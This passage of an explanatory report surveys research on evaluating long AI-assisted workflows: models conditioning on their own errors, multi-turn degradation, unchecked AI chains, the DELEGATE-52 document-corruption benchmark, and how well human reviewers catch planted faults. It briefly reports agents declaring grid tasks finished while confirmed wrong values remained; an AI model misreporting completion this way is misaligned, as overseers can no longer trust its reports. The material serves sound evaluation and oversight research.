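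The error eight steps ahead predicted the error at 100 steps much better than the one-step error did. Across 97 versions of the simulator, the rank correlations were 0.84 and 0.32, respectively. The one-step error ranked compressed copies of a single network well, but among the 57 networks that Singh had trained separately its correlation was −0.50, meaning that networks with lower one-step error tended to have higher error at 100 steps. A one-step score may therefore be adequate for comparing variants of one system but misleading for comparing systems trained in different ways, as with the phone and web agents that had trained on recorded demonstrations.

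The audit covers one robot with one gait on flat ground, and all its data come from simulation. The network that the robot's original researchers released doesn't fit the explanation, since it amplified small errors but still predicted well. Even eight-step accuracy didn't guarantee a useful simulator. Singh made 18 adjusted copies of the released network that predicted better than the original both one and eight steps ahead, but 13 of them produced walking programs that failed.

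### Language models that continue from their own mistakes

Sinha and colleagues tested whether language models make more new errors when their context contains their own earlier errors. They chose a task with trivial steps. The model receives a list of common words, each with a number between −99 and 99. At each turn it gets one word and must add its number to a running total. All but the smallest models got the first turn right almost every time, but Qwen3-32B, the best openly available model in the test, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs by turn 15.

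A turn counted as right if the model added the right number to its own previous total, even when that total was wrong. This excluded inherited errors, but single-turn accuracy still fell as the conversation went on.

The fall in accuracy could have come from the growing length of the conversation or from the errors in it. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones in the same format, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. The conversation was equally long in every condition, so any difference in accuracy came from the planted errors.

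With an error-free history, larger models did better at turn 100, and very large ones such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were almost perfect. As the share of planted errors rose, accuracy fell, including for the very large models. Sinha and colleagues call this *self-conditioning*. A language model is trained to produce a likely continuation of the text before it, and a text full of mistakes is likely to continue with more mistakes.

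They tried several remedies:

| Remedy | Effect on self-conditioning |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 models trained to reason before each answer ("thinking" models) | Accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable, even when every earlier answer was wrong |
| Keeping only the most recent turns in view | Clear improvement |
| Asking the model to recheck its earlier total at each turn | Mixed: an early gain for Gemma 3 models, then a sharper collapse as the extra text filled their memory; almost no gain for the Qwen3 thinking models |
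| Asking ordinary Gemma 3 models to reason step by step | Accuracy still fell as errors increased |

Dropping old turns works here because the model needs only the latest total. In the ridership report, doing this could remove the analyst's instruction to use only published council figures.

The task is artificial, so Sinha and colleagues also read records of failed runs on three agent benchmarks. They estimate that something similar to self-conditioning occurred in roughly 20% of the failures on GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (simulated household tasks). These figures are weaker evidence than the results from planting errors, because an agent that repeats a mistake may be influenced by the first one or may be unable to do the task.

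### Do newer models still do this?

The finding that thinking removes the effect comes from one model family, and *Contextual Drag* (2026) casts doubt on how far it extends. The paper found that showing reasoning models failed attempts at a problem biased their new attempts towards errors. Smaller open models were affected most, but frontier models also got worse. In the Game of 24, where the player combines numbers with arithmetic to make 24, new solutions were noticeably similar in structure to the wrong ones the model had been shown. Labelling the earlier attempt as incorrect was not enough to prevent this. When GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model, repeatedly revised its own answer, the answers got worse.

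The two results may be compatible. The Qwen3 models were given a new sum each turn, and of their earlier work the context kept only the answers, because the software removes their earlier reasoning from the conversation. The models in *Contextual Drag* were given a full failed attempt at the same problem they had to solve. An assistant that revises a draft of its own chapter is in the same situation as the models in *Contextual Drag*.

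*Pigeonholing* (2026) tested which wrong answers seven open models chose on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, after the user or the model had given wrong answers earlier in the conversation. More than 75% of the models' wrong choices repeated one of those errors. Each question has four options, so if the models chose evenly among the three wrong ones, they would repeat a single earlier error in only a third of their wrong choices. The models also became more confident after seeing an earlier answer, even an incorrect one.

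So the effect had not disappeared by 2026, although it seems weaker in stronger models. None of these experiments repeats the running-total test on the latest systems.

### Correcting the history but not the work

In the running-total task, an error exists only in the conversation, so correcting the history removes it. An agent's mistakes can also remain in files and databases. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) separated errors in the history from errors in files and databases, using two newer models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.

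In their first experiment, an agent fills in a grid, such as a weekly plan with a meal or venue in each square. The researchers saved 319 states in which an agent had entered a wrong value. They edited the history in different ways but left the wrong value in the grid, then let one of the two models take over. The score is the share of the next few unfinished or wrong squares that ended up right.

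| History shown to the model | Squares right at the end |
|---|---|
| Original history with the error | 50% |
| Original history plus a note without content | 51% |
| Original history plus a note that identifies the error and gives the right value | 66% |
| History rewritten as if the agent had entered the right value | 44% |

The last two versions contain the same correct value, but the rewritten history gave a worse result than no edit. A plausible reason is that the model treats the square as finished and doesn't go back to it. That can't fully explain the loss, because more than half of it occurred on other squares.

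The second experiment used AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps, and varied both the history and the database. When a change to the database had not taken effect, models completed 28% of tasks after a message reporting success and 45% after one reporting failure. When the change had taken effect, they completed 49% after the success message and 38% after the failure message. For six of eight models, the message's effect depended on whether the change had taken effect, at the confidence level the researchers had set.

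These experiments don't measure self-conditioning, because they don't compare histories with more and fewer errors. In the grid task, the errors also came from other models. Besides differing in truth from the rewritten history, the helpful note came as a message from the user and made clear that work remained. The results still matter for anyone who builds an isolated-step test by restoring a sound state. If the assistant's faulty table were replaced in the conversation but the spreadsheet on disk still contained the swapped figures, the next step would start from a state that is neither clean nor one the assistant produced.

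These mismatches also occur without any editing. Pakhomov and colleagues found that in 393 of the 1,074 grid runs that agents declared finished, the grid contained a wrong value that the environment had confirmed as saved.

### Instructions spread over several turns

An early answer can harm later ones even if it was reasonable when the model gave it. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) took 600 complete instructions from existing benchmarks and split each into pieces. One instruction asks how long Jay needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the user first asks only how long Jay needs to get ready, then supplies the other facts one message at a time. A model that answers before the user mentions the melting will give three hours, but the right answer is five.

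"LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation" reports on more than 200,000 simulated conversations with 15 models on six kinds of task, including programming, database queries and summaries. Scores were on average 39% lower when the instruction arrived in pieces over several messages than when it arrived whole. Models that received all the pieces in a single message kept 95% of their original performance, so splitting the text accounted for little of the drop. The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, declined about as much as the others.

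Each model attempted each instruction ten times. Scores for good attempts (the 90th percentile) fell by only 16%, but the gap between good and bad attempts (the 90th and 10th percentiles) more than doubled, to about 50 points on a 100-point scale, so a single run per task would be an unreliable measurement. For the two models tested in their least random mode, the gap was still around 30 points.

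Laban and colleagues found that models tend to propose complete answers too soon, fill gaps with assumptions and then rely too heavily on those answers. One of their extra tests helps to separate the effect of earlier answers from the effect of missing information. At the end of the conversation, the user repeated all the pieces of information in one message, so the model had everything it needed, but its earlier attempts were still in the conversation. The table gives average scores on four of the tasks.

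| | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| All pieces in one message, no earlier conversation | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One piece per message | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One piece per message, then all pieces repeated | 66.5 | 76.6 |

Repeating the instruction recovered less than half of the loss for GPT-4o mini and slightly more than half for GPT-4o. The remaining gaps of 18 and 14 points must come from the earlier conversation, since the final message contained the same information as the control's single message. This suggests that an analyst whose requirements have changed several times should collect them in one message and start a new conversation.

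All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the drop may be smaller for current ones. The design favoured the models by often giving them several tries and ending the conversation as soon as any answer was right. But it was also harder on them than many real conversations, because another language model played the user and revealed the instruction piece by piece without saying when an answer was wrong. A person who read "three hours" and remembered the melting snow might have pointed out the mistake.

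## Running the whole chain without human checks

In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) give an economic theory of how firms divide work between people and AI. They call a step *augmented* if an AI system carries it out and a person reviews the output before the work goes on. They call it *automated* if the output goes straight into the next AI step without review. The same assistant can therefore do both kinds of step within one piece of work.

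### One check for several steps

Their example is a data scientist whose job has five steps:

1. Define the business question.
2. Find and fetch the data.
3. Build the analysis.
4. Draft a report.
5. Present the findings.

She does steps 1 and 5 herself. She asks an AI system for the report (step 4), and in the same request the system fetches the data (step 2) and runs the analysis (step 3). She reads only the report, so steps 2 and 3 are automated and step 4 is augmented. The three steps form an *AI chain*, a series of consecutive AI steps in which a person reviews only the last output.

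The expected time she spends on a chain from step ℓ to step r is

t_r / (q_ℓ × … × q_r),

where t_r is the time for one attempt, including writing the request and checking the last output, and q_i is the probability that the AI system gets step i right. If the result is wrong, she starts the whole chain again. The average number of attempts is therefore 1 divided by the probability that every step succeeds.

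Suppose each attempt takes 30 minutes of her time, and the AI system gets steps 2, 3 and 4 right with probabilities of 90%, 80% and 90%. (All the numbers illustrating the formula are invented.) All three steps succeed together in 64.8% of attempts, which is less often than any one step succeeds, but the chain still takes her only about 46 minutes on average. Requesting and checking each step separately, at 30 minutes per attempt, would take her about 104 minutes.

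Now suppose she could build the analysis by hand in 35 minutes, compared with 37.5 minutes of her time if she used the AI system for that step alone. Doing step 3 by hand would split the chain, because she would have to check the data before using them and then request the report separately. The total would be about 102 minutes instead of 46. A firm may therefore give an AI system a step that a person does better. An evaluator who compared the two on step 3 alone would miss that using the AI system there shortens the whole job.

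Demirer and colleagues also looked for this pattern in data on real occupations, and found that AI was more likely to carry out a step if it also carried out the neighbouring steps. But a GPT model supplied the order of the steps in each occupation, so the finding depends on how well that order matches real work.

The formula also shows how the best number of checks depends on reliability. If all steps are equally reliable, with success probability q, and each attempt takes the same time t, then splitting n steps into chains of length L costs

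(n/L) × t / q^L.

This is lowest when L is about −1/ln(q). For the 20-step ridership report, if q is 95%, a single check at the end gives the lowest total, 2.8t, compared with 21t for checking every step. If q is 90%, two checks give the lowest total, 5.7t. The total for a single check is then 8.2t because the analyst has to start again so often.

These figures are optimistic. The theory assumes that failures are independent, that checking the last output takes the same time however long the chain is, and that the person recognises every failure from that output. For the last assumption to hold, the data scientist would have to see from the report that the AI system had fetched the wrong data. An analyst who reads only the calculation based on the swapped ridership figures may approve it, in which case the chain takes her little time but the work is wrong.

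### The segment as the unit of evaluation

By this definition, every step of an unchecked segment except the last is automated. The AI system does all 20 steps of the ridership report, and the analyst checks its work after steps 5, 10, 15 and 20. The other 16 steps are therefore automated, even if her employer calls the software an assistant and her the human in the loop.

An evaluator should therefore give the segment one score. For steps 6 to 10, the evaluator starts from sound work after step 5, lets the assistant continue without help, and scores everything the analyst would receive. That includes the table from step 9 as well as the output of step 10, because the table stays in the report whether or not she reads it, and later chapters will use it.

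Developers sometimes have a second AI system review or direct the work of the first. This may improve the result, but the second system becomes part of the automated segment, so the evaluator has to test the two together. Splitting the work can also hide errors from the system that needs to respond to them. *Lost in Delegation* (2026) compared single search agents with arrangements in which one agent, the orchestrator, passes work to another, the executor. When a website refuses access, a single agent gets the error directly and can try a different source. With delegation, the orchestrator receives only the executor's final response.

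On questions where a website had refused access, single agents answered about 73% correctly, compared with 52% when delegation was optional and 54% when it was forced. The hidden errors may explain part of this gap, but we can't tell how much from this comparison. Refusals were also more common under delegation, so the affected questions may have differed between the arrangements.

### How DELEGATE-52 tests twenty edits in a row

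Scoring a long unchecked run is difficult because each edit changes the document, and an expert would have to write a reference for every version. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026), a team at Microsoft avoids this by using edits that can be undone. Their benchmark, DELEGATE-52, has 310 work environments from 52 professional domains, such as accounting, programming, crystallography and music notation. Each contains a real document and five to ten pairs of instructions. In one pair, the first instruction might be to split an accounting ledger into a separate file for each expense category, and the second to merge the files back into one ledger.

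If M is the model, s the original document, x→ the forward instruction and x← the instruction that reverses it, then

t = M(s; x→) and ŝ = M(t; x←).

A perfect model would return a document ŝ equivalent to s, so the evaluator can compare ŝ with s and needs no reference for t. Each *round trip* consists of two interactions. The main experiment chained ten round trips, or 20 interactions. Each round trip started from the document that the previous one had produced, and no person checked or repaired anything in between.

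Every interaction took place in a new session. The model saw the instruction, the current files and some irrelevant documents on related topics, but no earlier conversation. It therefore couldn't copy the original document from its history, and mistakes in earlier conversation couldn't prompt new ones (self-conditioning). Anything carried over from one interaction to the next had to be in the files. Philippe Laban, one of the researchers, told VentureBeat (*Frontier AI models don't just delete document content*) that the models also weren't told whether an instruction was a forward edit or its reversal.

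For each domain, the team wrote a program that breaks a document into its parts, such as the ingredients and steps of a recipe, and scores how similar two documents are, from 0 to 100%. General measures were poor substitutes for these programs. GPT 5.4's ratings of how similar two documents were in meaning had a rank correlation of 0.63 with the programs' scores, and the correlation fell to 0.47 when the documents had similar lengths. Model judges tended to give high ratings to documents that looked right but contained serious errors, so an evaluator who asks a model to grade the end product of an unchecked run may miss much of the damage.

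### How much of the documents survived

Laban, Schnabel and Neville tested 19 models. After 20 interactions, the documents had lost about half of their content on average, counting content that was still present but wrong as lost. With the three best models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT 5.4), the average loss was 25%.

The results differed widely between domains. The team called a model ready for delegated work in a domain if it scored at least 98% after 20 interactions. Most models reached that level in Python programming and in no other domain. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model overall, reached it in 11 of the 52 domains. Models generally did better on documents with a repetitive or formal structure than on ordinary prose, such as recipes and fiction.

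Most of the average 25% loss came from a few large failures, not from a little damage at each edit. The team counted a *critical failure* whenever the score fell by at least 10 points in one round trip. These failures made up 81% to 97% of all score drops, depending on the model, though the paper's main text gives the share as about 80%. By the end, 38% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs, 50% of Claude 4.6 Opus's and 55% of GPT 5.4's had contained at least one critical failure. The other runs had only smaller losses, so the average describes few individual documents well.

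The team also separated missing content from wrong content in the 38 domains where counting the parts of a document made sense. Let c be the share of the expected parts that are present, up to a maximum of 1, and s the similarity score as a fraction. Then 1 − c measures deletion and c − s measures corruption. If a recipe with ten ingredients comes back with nine, and the score is 0.7, deletion accounts for 0.1 of the loss and corruption for 0.2. (The recipe's numbers are invented.)

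Deletion caused 70–73% of the loss for two of the weakest models, GPT 4o and GPT 5 Nano, but only 22–27% for Claude 4.6 Opus and Claude 4.6 Sonnet. A reader may notice a missing section because the document is shorter, but a wrong amount in a complete ledger is harder to spot because it looks like any other entry.

### Predicting the end from the first round trip

The first round trip starts from an undamaged document, so its score is the closest DELEGATE-52 comes to scoring a step in isolation. If every later round trip preserved the same share of the remaining content, the score after ten round trips would be the first score raised to the tenth power, as in the product rule for flawless runs. The table compares this prediction with the measured result for six models.

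| Model | Score after 2 interactions | Predicted after 20 | Measured after 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3% | 56% | 71.5% |
| GPT 5.2 | 92.7% | 47% | 66.1% |
| GPT 5 | 91.5% | 41% | 48.3% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1% | 39% | 64.1% |
| GPT 5.1 | 90.8% | 38% | 60.5% |
| GPT 4.1 | 88.9% | 31% | 49.5% |

All six predictions are too low. One reason is that errors cluster in some documents, such as recipes, and a single average rate doesn't allow for that. Another is that an environment has only five to ten pairs of edits, so many occur twice in ten round trips, and repeated edits do less damage than new ones.

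The rule also puts GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 in the wrong order. GPT 5 led by 0.4 points after the first round trip, and the rule predicts that it would finish about 2 points ahead, but Kimi K2.5 finished almost 16 points ahead. GPT 5 fell from third among the six models in the table after one round trip to last after ten, slightly below the older GPT 4.1. An evaluator choosing between GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 after one round trip would have picked the wrong model for long unchecked work.

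The rate of critical failures helps to explain this. After one round trip, 14.9% of GPT 5's runs had contained a critical failure, compared with 18.5% of Kimi K2.5's. GPT 5 had the higher share for any longer run, at 29.4% against 26.2% after two round trips and 71.5% against 61.3% after ten.

Scores sometimes rose again. Kimi K2.5's drops added up to 42.8 points per run on average, but its final loss was 35.9 points, so it must have regained about 7 points. GPT 5 regained about 3. The two models' final losses differ mostly because of how much damage they did and partly because of how much they repaired. A later edit can't bring back content that is no longer in any file, but it may move a misplaced entry to the right section or fix a formatting error.

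### Conditions that matter more in long runs

Some conditions that had little effect at first lowered scores considerably by the end. Removing the irrelevant documents raised GPT 5.2's score by 0.7 points after two interactions and by 8.4 points after 20. It lowered GPT 4.1's score slightly after two interactions but raised it by 2.8 points after 20. A developer who tested only the first interactions might conclude that a few irrelevant files from a search tool don't matter.

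Document size had a similar effect. In a separate test with GPT 5.4 in five domains, scores for documents of about 1,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process) fell from 97.3% after two interactions to 91.4% after 20. Scores for documents of about 10,000 tokens fell from 90.1% to 59.9%. The gap between short and long documents grew from 7 points to more than 31. Most documents in the main experiment had between 2,000 and 5,000 tokens, which is short for a professional report.

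To find out whether repetition or variety caused the damage, the team had four models repeat one pair of edits ten times and compared the results with those from a mixture of edits. The two conditions were almost equal after one round trip, but by the end GPT 5.4 scored 87.1% with the repeated pair and 66.9% with the mixture. Repeating one step many times is therefore a poor substitute for running a varied workflow.

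The damage continued in longer runs. With 100 interactions, GPT 5.4 ended at 58.7% and GPT 4.1 at 33.3%. The decline slowed, but the team found no sign of it stopping, even though the edits were repeats of earlier ones.

Tools did not prevent the damage. The team gave four models a basic *agentic harness*, software that let them run Python code and read and write files. All four did worse with it after 20 interactions:

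| Model | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 71.5% | 68.3% |
| GPT 5.2 | 66.1% | 63.4% |
| GPT 5.1 | 60.5% | 52.1% |
| GPT 4.1 | 49.5% | 40.4% |

Laban told VentureBeat that the harness lowered scores because models can't yet write reliable programs on the spot for so many kinds of file. When a program fails, they read and rewrite the whole file, which causes more errors. He recommended tools made for one domain, such as a function that moves an entry within a ledger, but the experiment didn't test such tools. The harness lowered scores by about 3 points for the two newest models and by 8 or 9 for the two oldest, so the disadvantage may be shrinking.

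### What a round trip can miss

A model could score 100% on a round-trip test by returning the document unchanged both times. To check for this, Laban, Schnabel and Neville had GPT 5.4 classify 12,409 edits. The models had attempted all or part of the instruction in 93.8% of them. Among edits from round trips that scored below 20%, the share was still 82.3%, so the low scores came mainly from failed attempts rather than refusals.

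But 16.7% of all edits were only partial attempts. If a model moves only half of the ledger's entries into separate files, merging them again is easier than it should be, and the score may be too high. A poor forward edit can also score well if the model can reverse it. The test measures how well content survives editing, so a high score is only weak evidence that the ledger was split well.

The method can also be too harsh. Sorting the sections of a document destroys their original order, so the model is told to record that order in an extra file. If the model makes a mistake in this file, it may be unable to restore the original, even though the sorted document was exactly what the user wanted. In ordinary work, a user would rarely ask for half of all edits to be undone, and the damage from 20 forward edits could be larger or smaller than that from ten round trips.

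A low score also doesn't show whether the error occurred in the original edit or in its reversal. Some edits, such as "make this recipe more appealing", can't be reversed because many originals could have led to the same result. DELEGATE-52 leaves out such edits, along with planning, communication and decisions. In the ridership report, it could represent reordering the reference list or splitting a table by year, but not drafting the chapter that explains the decline.

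### What the 25% does and doesn't mean

Some press reports confused the damage after a long run with the failure rate of a single interaction. IT Brew, a technology news site, wrote that the best systems "corrupted data about one-quarter of the time". The 25% is the average share of a document's content that was missing or wrong after 20 interactions. GPT 5.4 lost 5.7% in its first round trip, and about one run in seven had a critical failure at that point. Readers who take 25% as the failure rate of one edit would overestimate the risk of a single request and miss how the risk grows when nobody checks.

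Microsoft's later clarification, *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, describes DELEGATE-52 as a stress test of delegated work with limited human intervention. The test did not measure task completion, user satisfaction or how well AI systems work under closer supervision. According to the note, the strong models lost between about 19% and 34% over 20 interactions, but less than 1% on average in Python.

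Microsoft says current products can reduce the damage with verification procedures, specialised tools and human oversight. This is plausible, since the basic harness in the experiment had none of these, but the note gives no measurements of how much they help, and Microsoft sells such products. A company that relies on this argument would have to rerun the test with its own safeguards.

The results may also be out of date for the newest models. The November 2024 version of GPT 4o scored 14.7% after 20 interactions, and GPT 5.4, from March 2026, scored 71.5%. Laban told VentureBeat that if this progress continues, models will soon reach the top of the scale. Companies have released stronger models since the experiment, so 25% is best read as a result for the leading models of early 2026. Progress was uneven, as GPT 5's poor result shows, and a new model that scores better on short tasks hasn't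 necessarily improved on long ones.

### When to use an unchecked run

An unchecked run is the right test for a claim about automation. If a company wants an assistant to update its ledgers overnight, with nobody checking them until morning, the evaluator should reproduce those conditions and score the ledgers as they are in the morning. The same applies to every part of a supervised workflow that runs unchecked.

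Running the chain without human checks also works as a stress test, because errors that a person would normally remove stay in the work and have time to cause further damage. The effect of irrelevant documents in DELEGATE-52 showed up this way. The evaluator can also change one condition at a time without the variation caused by different people noticing different things.

A third use is to decide how long the unchecked segments should be. Suppose a firm accepts a critical failure in at most 15% of segments. In DELEGATE-52, 13.9% of GPT 5.4's runs had a critical failure within two interactions and 23.5% within four, so the firm would have to check after every two. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the share was 13.2% within four interactions and 16.4% within six, so the firm could check after every four. The firm would need figures from its own documents, and the calculation assumes that each check catches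 all the errors, so that the next segment doesn't start from damaged work.

VentureBeat concludes from the sudden failures that people should review the work as it proceeds instead of once at the end. The data partly support this. With a single check after 20 interactions, more than half of GPT 5.4's documents would contain damage from at least one critical failure, unless a later edit had repaired it, and the reviewer would have to find which of the 20 edits caused it. But more frequent reviews take more time. Under the cost formula, whether they are worth it depends on how often the segment fails and how much of it someone would have to redo.

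An unchecked run is a poor test of how useful an assistant is to someone who works with it closely. If an assistant stops to ask which of two fare tables to use, nobody answers, and it may do worse than one that guesses. Supervised work can also score lower than the unchecked run, because a person can replace a correct figure with a wrong one.

### Successes that needed a person

Records of real work often count tasks that an agent completed alone together with tasks it completed with human help. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes how the company's researchers use coding agents. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether the agents succeeded at their tasks, and grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would need. Success rates generally rose between January and July 2026. But over the last six months, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour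 group involved at least one human intervention.

These successes are evidence of what researchers and agents can do together, so counting all of them as automation would credit the agents with the researchers' corrections. In the same post, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", meaning a system that carries out well-defined research tasks "under human direction". That definition allows for human help, so the intervention figure doesn't contradict the announcement. A claim that agents can do the same tasks alone would need evidence from runs without human help.

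A run without interventions wasn't necessarily unchecked, either, because a researcher may have read every intermediate result and found nothing to change. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was running 3.1 eight-hour workdays of agent time for every workday of human labour. Researchers can't have followed all of this work as it happened, but the post doesn't report how much of it they inspected.

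The share of successes with interventions also cannot be turned into a success rate for agents working alone. Suppose researchers give an agent 100 tasks (the numbers are invented). It succeeds at 60, 33 of them with an intervention, and fails at 40, 25 of them with an intervention. The 27 successes and 15 failures without interventions would have ended the same way if the researchers had never intervened. The other 58 tasks could have succeeded or failed, because the agent might have recovered without help or the help might have made things worse. The agent's success rate on its own could therefore be anywhere from 27% to 85%. To narrow this range, OpenAI would have to repeat some of the tasks that involved interventions from the same starting point and let the agent finish them without help.

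## What a human check catches and misses

A check removes an error only if the person inspects the faulty output, notices the fault and repairs it. The error model for unchecked runs can include this with two more quantities, the check coverage c and the catch rate d. If each step goes wrong with probability e, people catch a share cd of the faults. The probability that a step leaves a fault in the work is therefore

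e(1 − cd),

and by the product rule, the share of n-step runs that end with no fault is [1 − e(1 − cd)]^n. The table applies this to 20 steps with e = 5% and d = 80%. (All rates used to illustrate the formulas are invented.)

| Steps checked | Errors that escape, per step | Clean runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 36% |
| One in five | 4.2% | 42% |
| Half | 3% | 54% |
| All | 1% | 82% |

The second row covers the analyst who reads only outputs 5, 10, 15 and 20 of her ridership report. Her four checks raise the share of clean runs by just six percentage points.

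The formula assumes that errors at different steps are independent, that later steps don't fix earlier errors, and that each check happens before the next step uses the output. Trials that vary the number of checkpoints can test whether real checks combine as the formula predicts. The formula also assumes that people choose which outputs to inspect without regard to risk. If the analyst mainly checks the calculations, and most errors occur there, c should be the share of faulty outputs she inspects, which is higher than the share of all outputs she inspects.

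Another assumption is that nobody spoils correct work. If a reviewer damages a share f of the correct outputs she inspects, a step leaves the work clean with probability

(1 − e)(1 − cf) + ecd.

When a person checks every step, 82% of runs are clean if the checker never makes a correct output faulty, but only 67% are clean if this happens to 1% of correct outputs (f = 1%). If f is above about 4.2%, checking every step produces fewer clean runs than checking none. Even a small rate of bad corrections matters because correct outputs are much more common than faulty ones.

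### When the less accurate assistant wins

Suppose a firm is choosing between two assistants for 20-step reports. Assistant A makes fewer errors, but reviewers find B's errors much easier to catch (the numbers are again invented):

| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate per step | 3% | 5% |
| Catch rate | 40% | 90% |
| Clean runs without checks | 54% | 36% |
| Clean runs with every step checked | 70% | 90% |

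A performs better than B on isolated steps and in unchecked runs, but B performs better when people check every step. B overtakes A once reviewers check more than about 61% of the steps. Reviewers also have more to do with B, repairing an average of 0.9 faults per report, compared with 0.24 with A.

Catch rates could differ like this if B tends to delete content, as some weaker models did in DELEGATE-52, and A tends to corrupt it, as some stronger models did. A catch rate therefore depends on the assistant as well as the reviewer, so an evaluator can't assume that a rate measured with one assistant holds for another.

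### Measuring the catch rate

Records of ordinary work don't show the catch rate, because nobody knows about the faults that reviewers missed. To measure it, an evaluator can plant known faults in some outputs, mix these with sound ones and give them all to reviewers who don't know which are which. The catch rate is the share of planted faults that the reviewers notice and repair. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of sound outputs that they reject or change without good reason.

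The planted faults should resemble the assistant's own, so errors from its unchecked runs are a good source. The planted faults should also be about as rare as faults in real use, because reviewers who find one in every second output may start to look harder than they would at work.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test with planted errors. Claude Code is a coding agent that can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work with it, and partway through each session replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

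If reviewers caught 13.6% of an assistant's errors, checking all 20 steps of a report would raise the share of error-free runs only from 36% to 41%. But the testers had little to lose in a test environment, and they might have been more careful with their own code. On the other hand, they knew they were being evaluated, though not on what. The decline over a session could come from fatigue, or the testers who got through 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest. Anthropic used the result to argue for replacing manual approval with an automated check, so it had an interest in the outcome.

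It also gives no false-alarm rate for the testers, which makes the 13.6% harder to interpret. A reviewer who rejects everything has a catch rate of 100%. *Signal detection theory* separates a reviewer's ability to tell faulty outputs from sound ones from her readiness to raise an alarm. In its standard form,

sensitivity = z(H) − z(F),

where H is the share of faulty outputs she flags, F is the share of sound outputs she flags, and z converts each share into a position on the normal curve.

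*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) uses this model to calculate how well an organisation would detect errors if its automated checker failed. In one invented case, reviewers with a false-alarm rate of 5% detect 21.5% of errors. If they accept a false-alarm rate of 20%, they detect 50.6%. Their sensitivity, meaning their ability to tell good work from bad, is about 0.86 at both rates, so they detect more errors only because they flag more work.

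An evaluator should also time the reviews, including those of sound outputs, which take up most of a reviewer's day. Suppose each review takes three minutes, 5% of outputs are faulty and reviewers catch 80% of the faults. The firm then pays for 75 minutes of reviewing per fault caught, excluding repairs.

### Checking after seeing the answer

Suppose the analyst calculates the change in ridership herself before she looks at the assistant's figure. If she is right 90% of the time, whether or not the assistant is, then at least 90% of its wrong figures will differ from hers, and she will know to investigate. If she reads the assistant's figure first, she has to find a reason to doubt it. She already has a number in mind, she will probably look at the sources it cited, and if it overlooked a source, nothing on the page will show the omission. She may catch far fewer errors this way, even though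 she is just as good at arithmetic. Calculating first is the better check, but it takes about as long as doing the step without the assistant.

A second reviewer who reads the same answer may not help much. If two reviewers each catch 60% of faults and their misses are independent, together they miss 16%. If both overlook the same subtle faults, they still miss 40%.

Psychologists studied these problems long before language models. *Automation bias* is the tendency to let an automated aid replace one's own search for evidence. *Complacency* means monitoring a system less closely because it usually works. Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed research on both in 2010. According to Gan and Gan's summary of the review's findings on automation bias, people with an imperfect aid miss problems it doesn't flag and follow its wrong advice. Experts do this too, and training and instructions haven't prevented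 it.

People may also get worse at checking if they rely on an aid for long enough. Gan and Gan cite an observational study of colonoscopy by Budzyń and colleagues (2025). After several centres introduced AI-assisted detection, doctors found an adenoma (a growth that can become cancerous) in 22.4% of the procedures they did without AI, down from 28.4% before. The doctors may have lost some skill, but a change in their effort or in the mix of patients could also explain the fall.

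An evaluator who tests reviewers only with their usual tools wouldn't notice that they had become worse at catching errors without them. In Gan and Gan's model, an organisation with a very good automated checker detects 99.3% of errors while the checker works, compared with 86.8% for one with a weaker checker. But the first organisation stops paying for practice, and when the checker fails, its staff detect only 21.5% of errors, while the second organisation's staff detect 75.0%. These figures come from a calculation, so they show how a reversal could occur rather than how often it does. If a company expects its staff to take over when a tool fails, the evaluator has to measure their catch rate without the tool.

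### Reviewing a finished run

At the end of an unchecked segment, a reviewer has to judge several steps at once. The cost formula for AI chains assumed that she recognises every failure from the last output. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how well people do this in *From Review to Reuse*. Their 20 participants, who all used AI agents at least weekly, watched an agent complete office tasks and then judged whether it had succeeded. Every run contained an error. In some, the agent didn't follow the prompt, and in others the prompt didn't match the participant's assigned task.

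In one condition, participants saw the prompt, a list of completed steps and the final outputs, much as in current chat products. In the other, they could also open a graph of the agent's steps, made by the program Trace2Flow, and see each step's inputs and outputs. Every participant worked in both conditions, on different tasks. They judged the agent's run correctly in 7 of 23 sessions (30%) without the graph and in 15 of 23 (65%) with it.

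| Error in the run | Correct without graph | Correct with graph |
|---|---|---|
| Agent accepted a fictional place in a CV as European | 2 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Prompt sent relevant and irrelevant news articles to the wrong places | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Prompt left out the separate list of non-fiction books | 4 of 6 | 5 of 5 |
| Agent added customer reviews that were already in the spreadsheet | 0 of 5 | 2 of 6 |

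The graph helped participants most with the news articles, where the error was visible in the structure of the run, and least with the CV, where they had to question the content of a document. With the customer reviews, the graph showed that the agent had read the old entries without using them, but most participants overlooked this.

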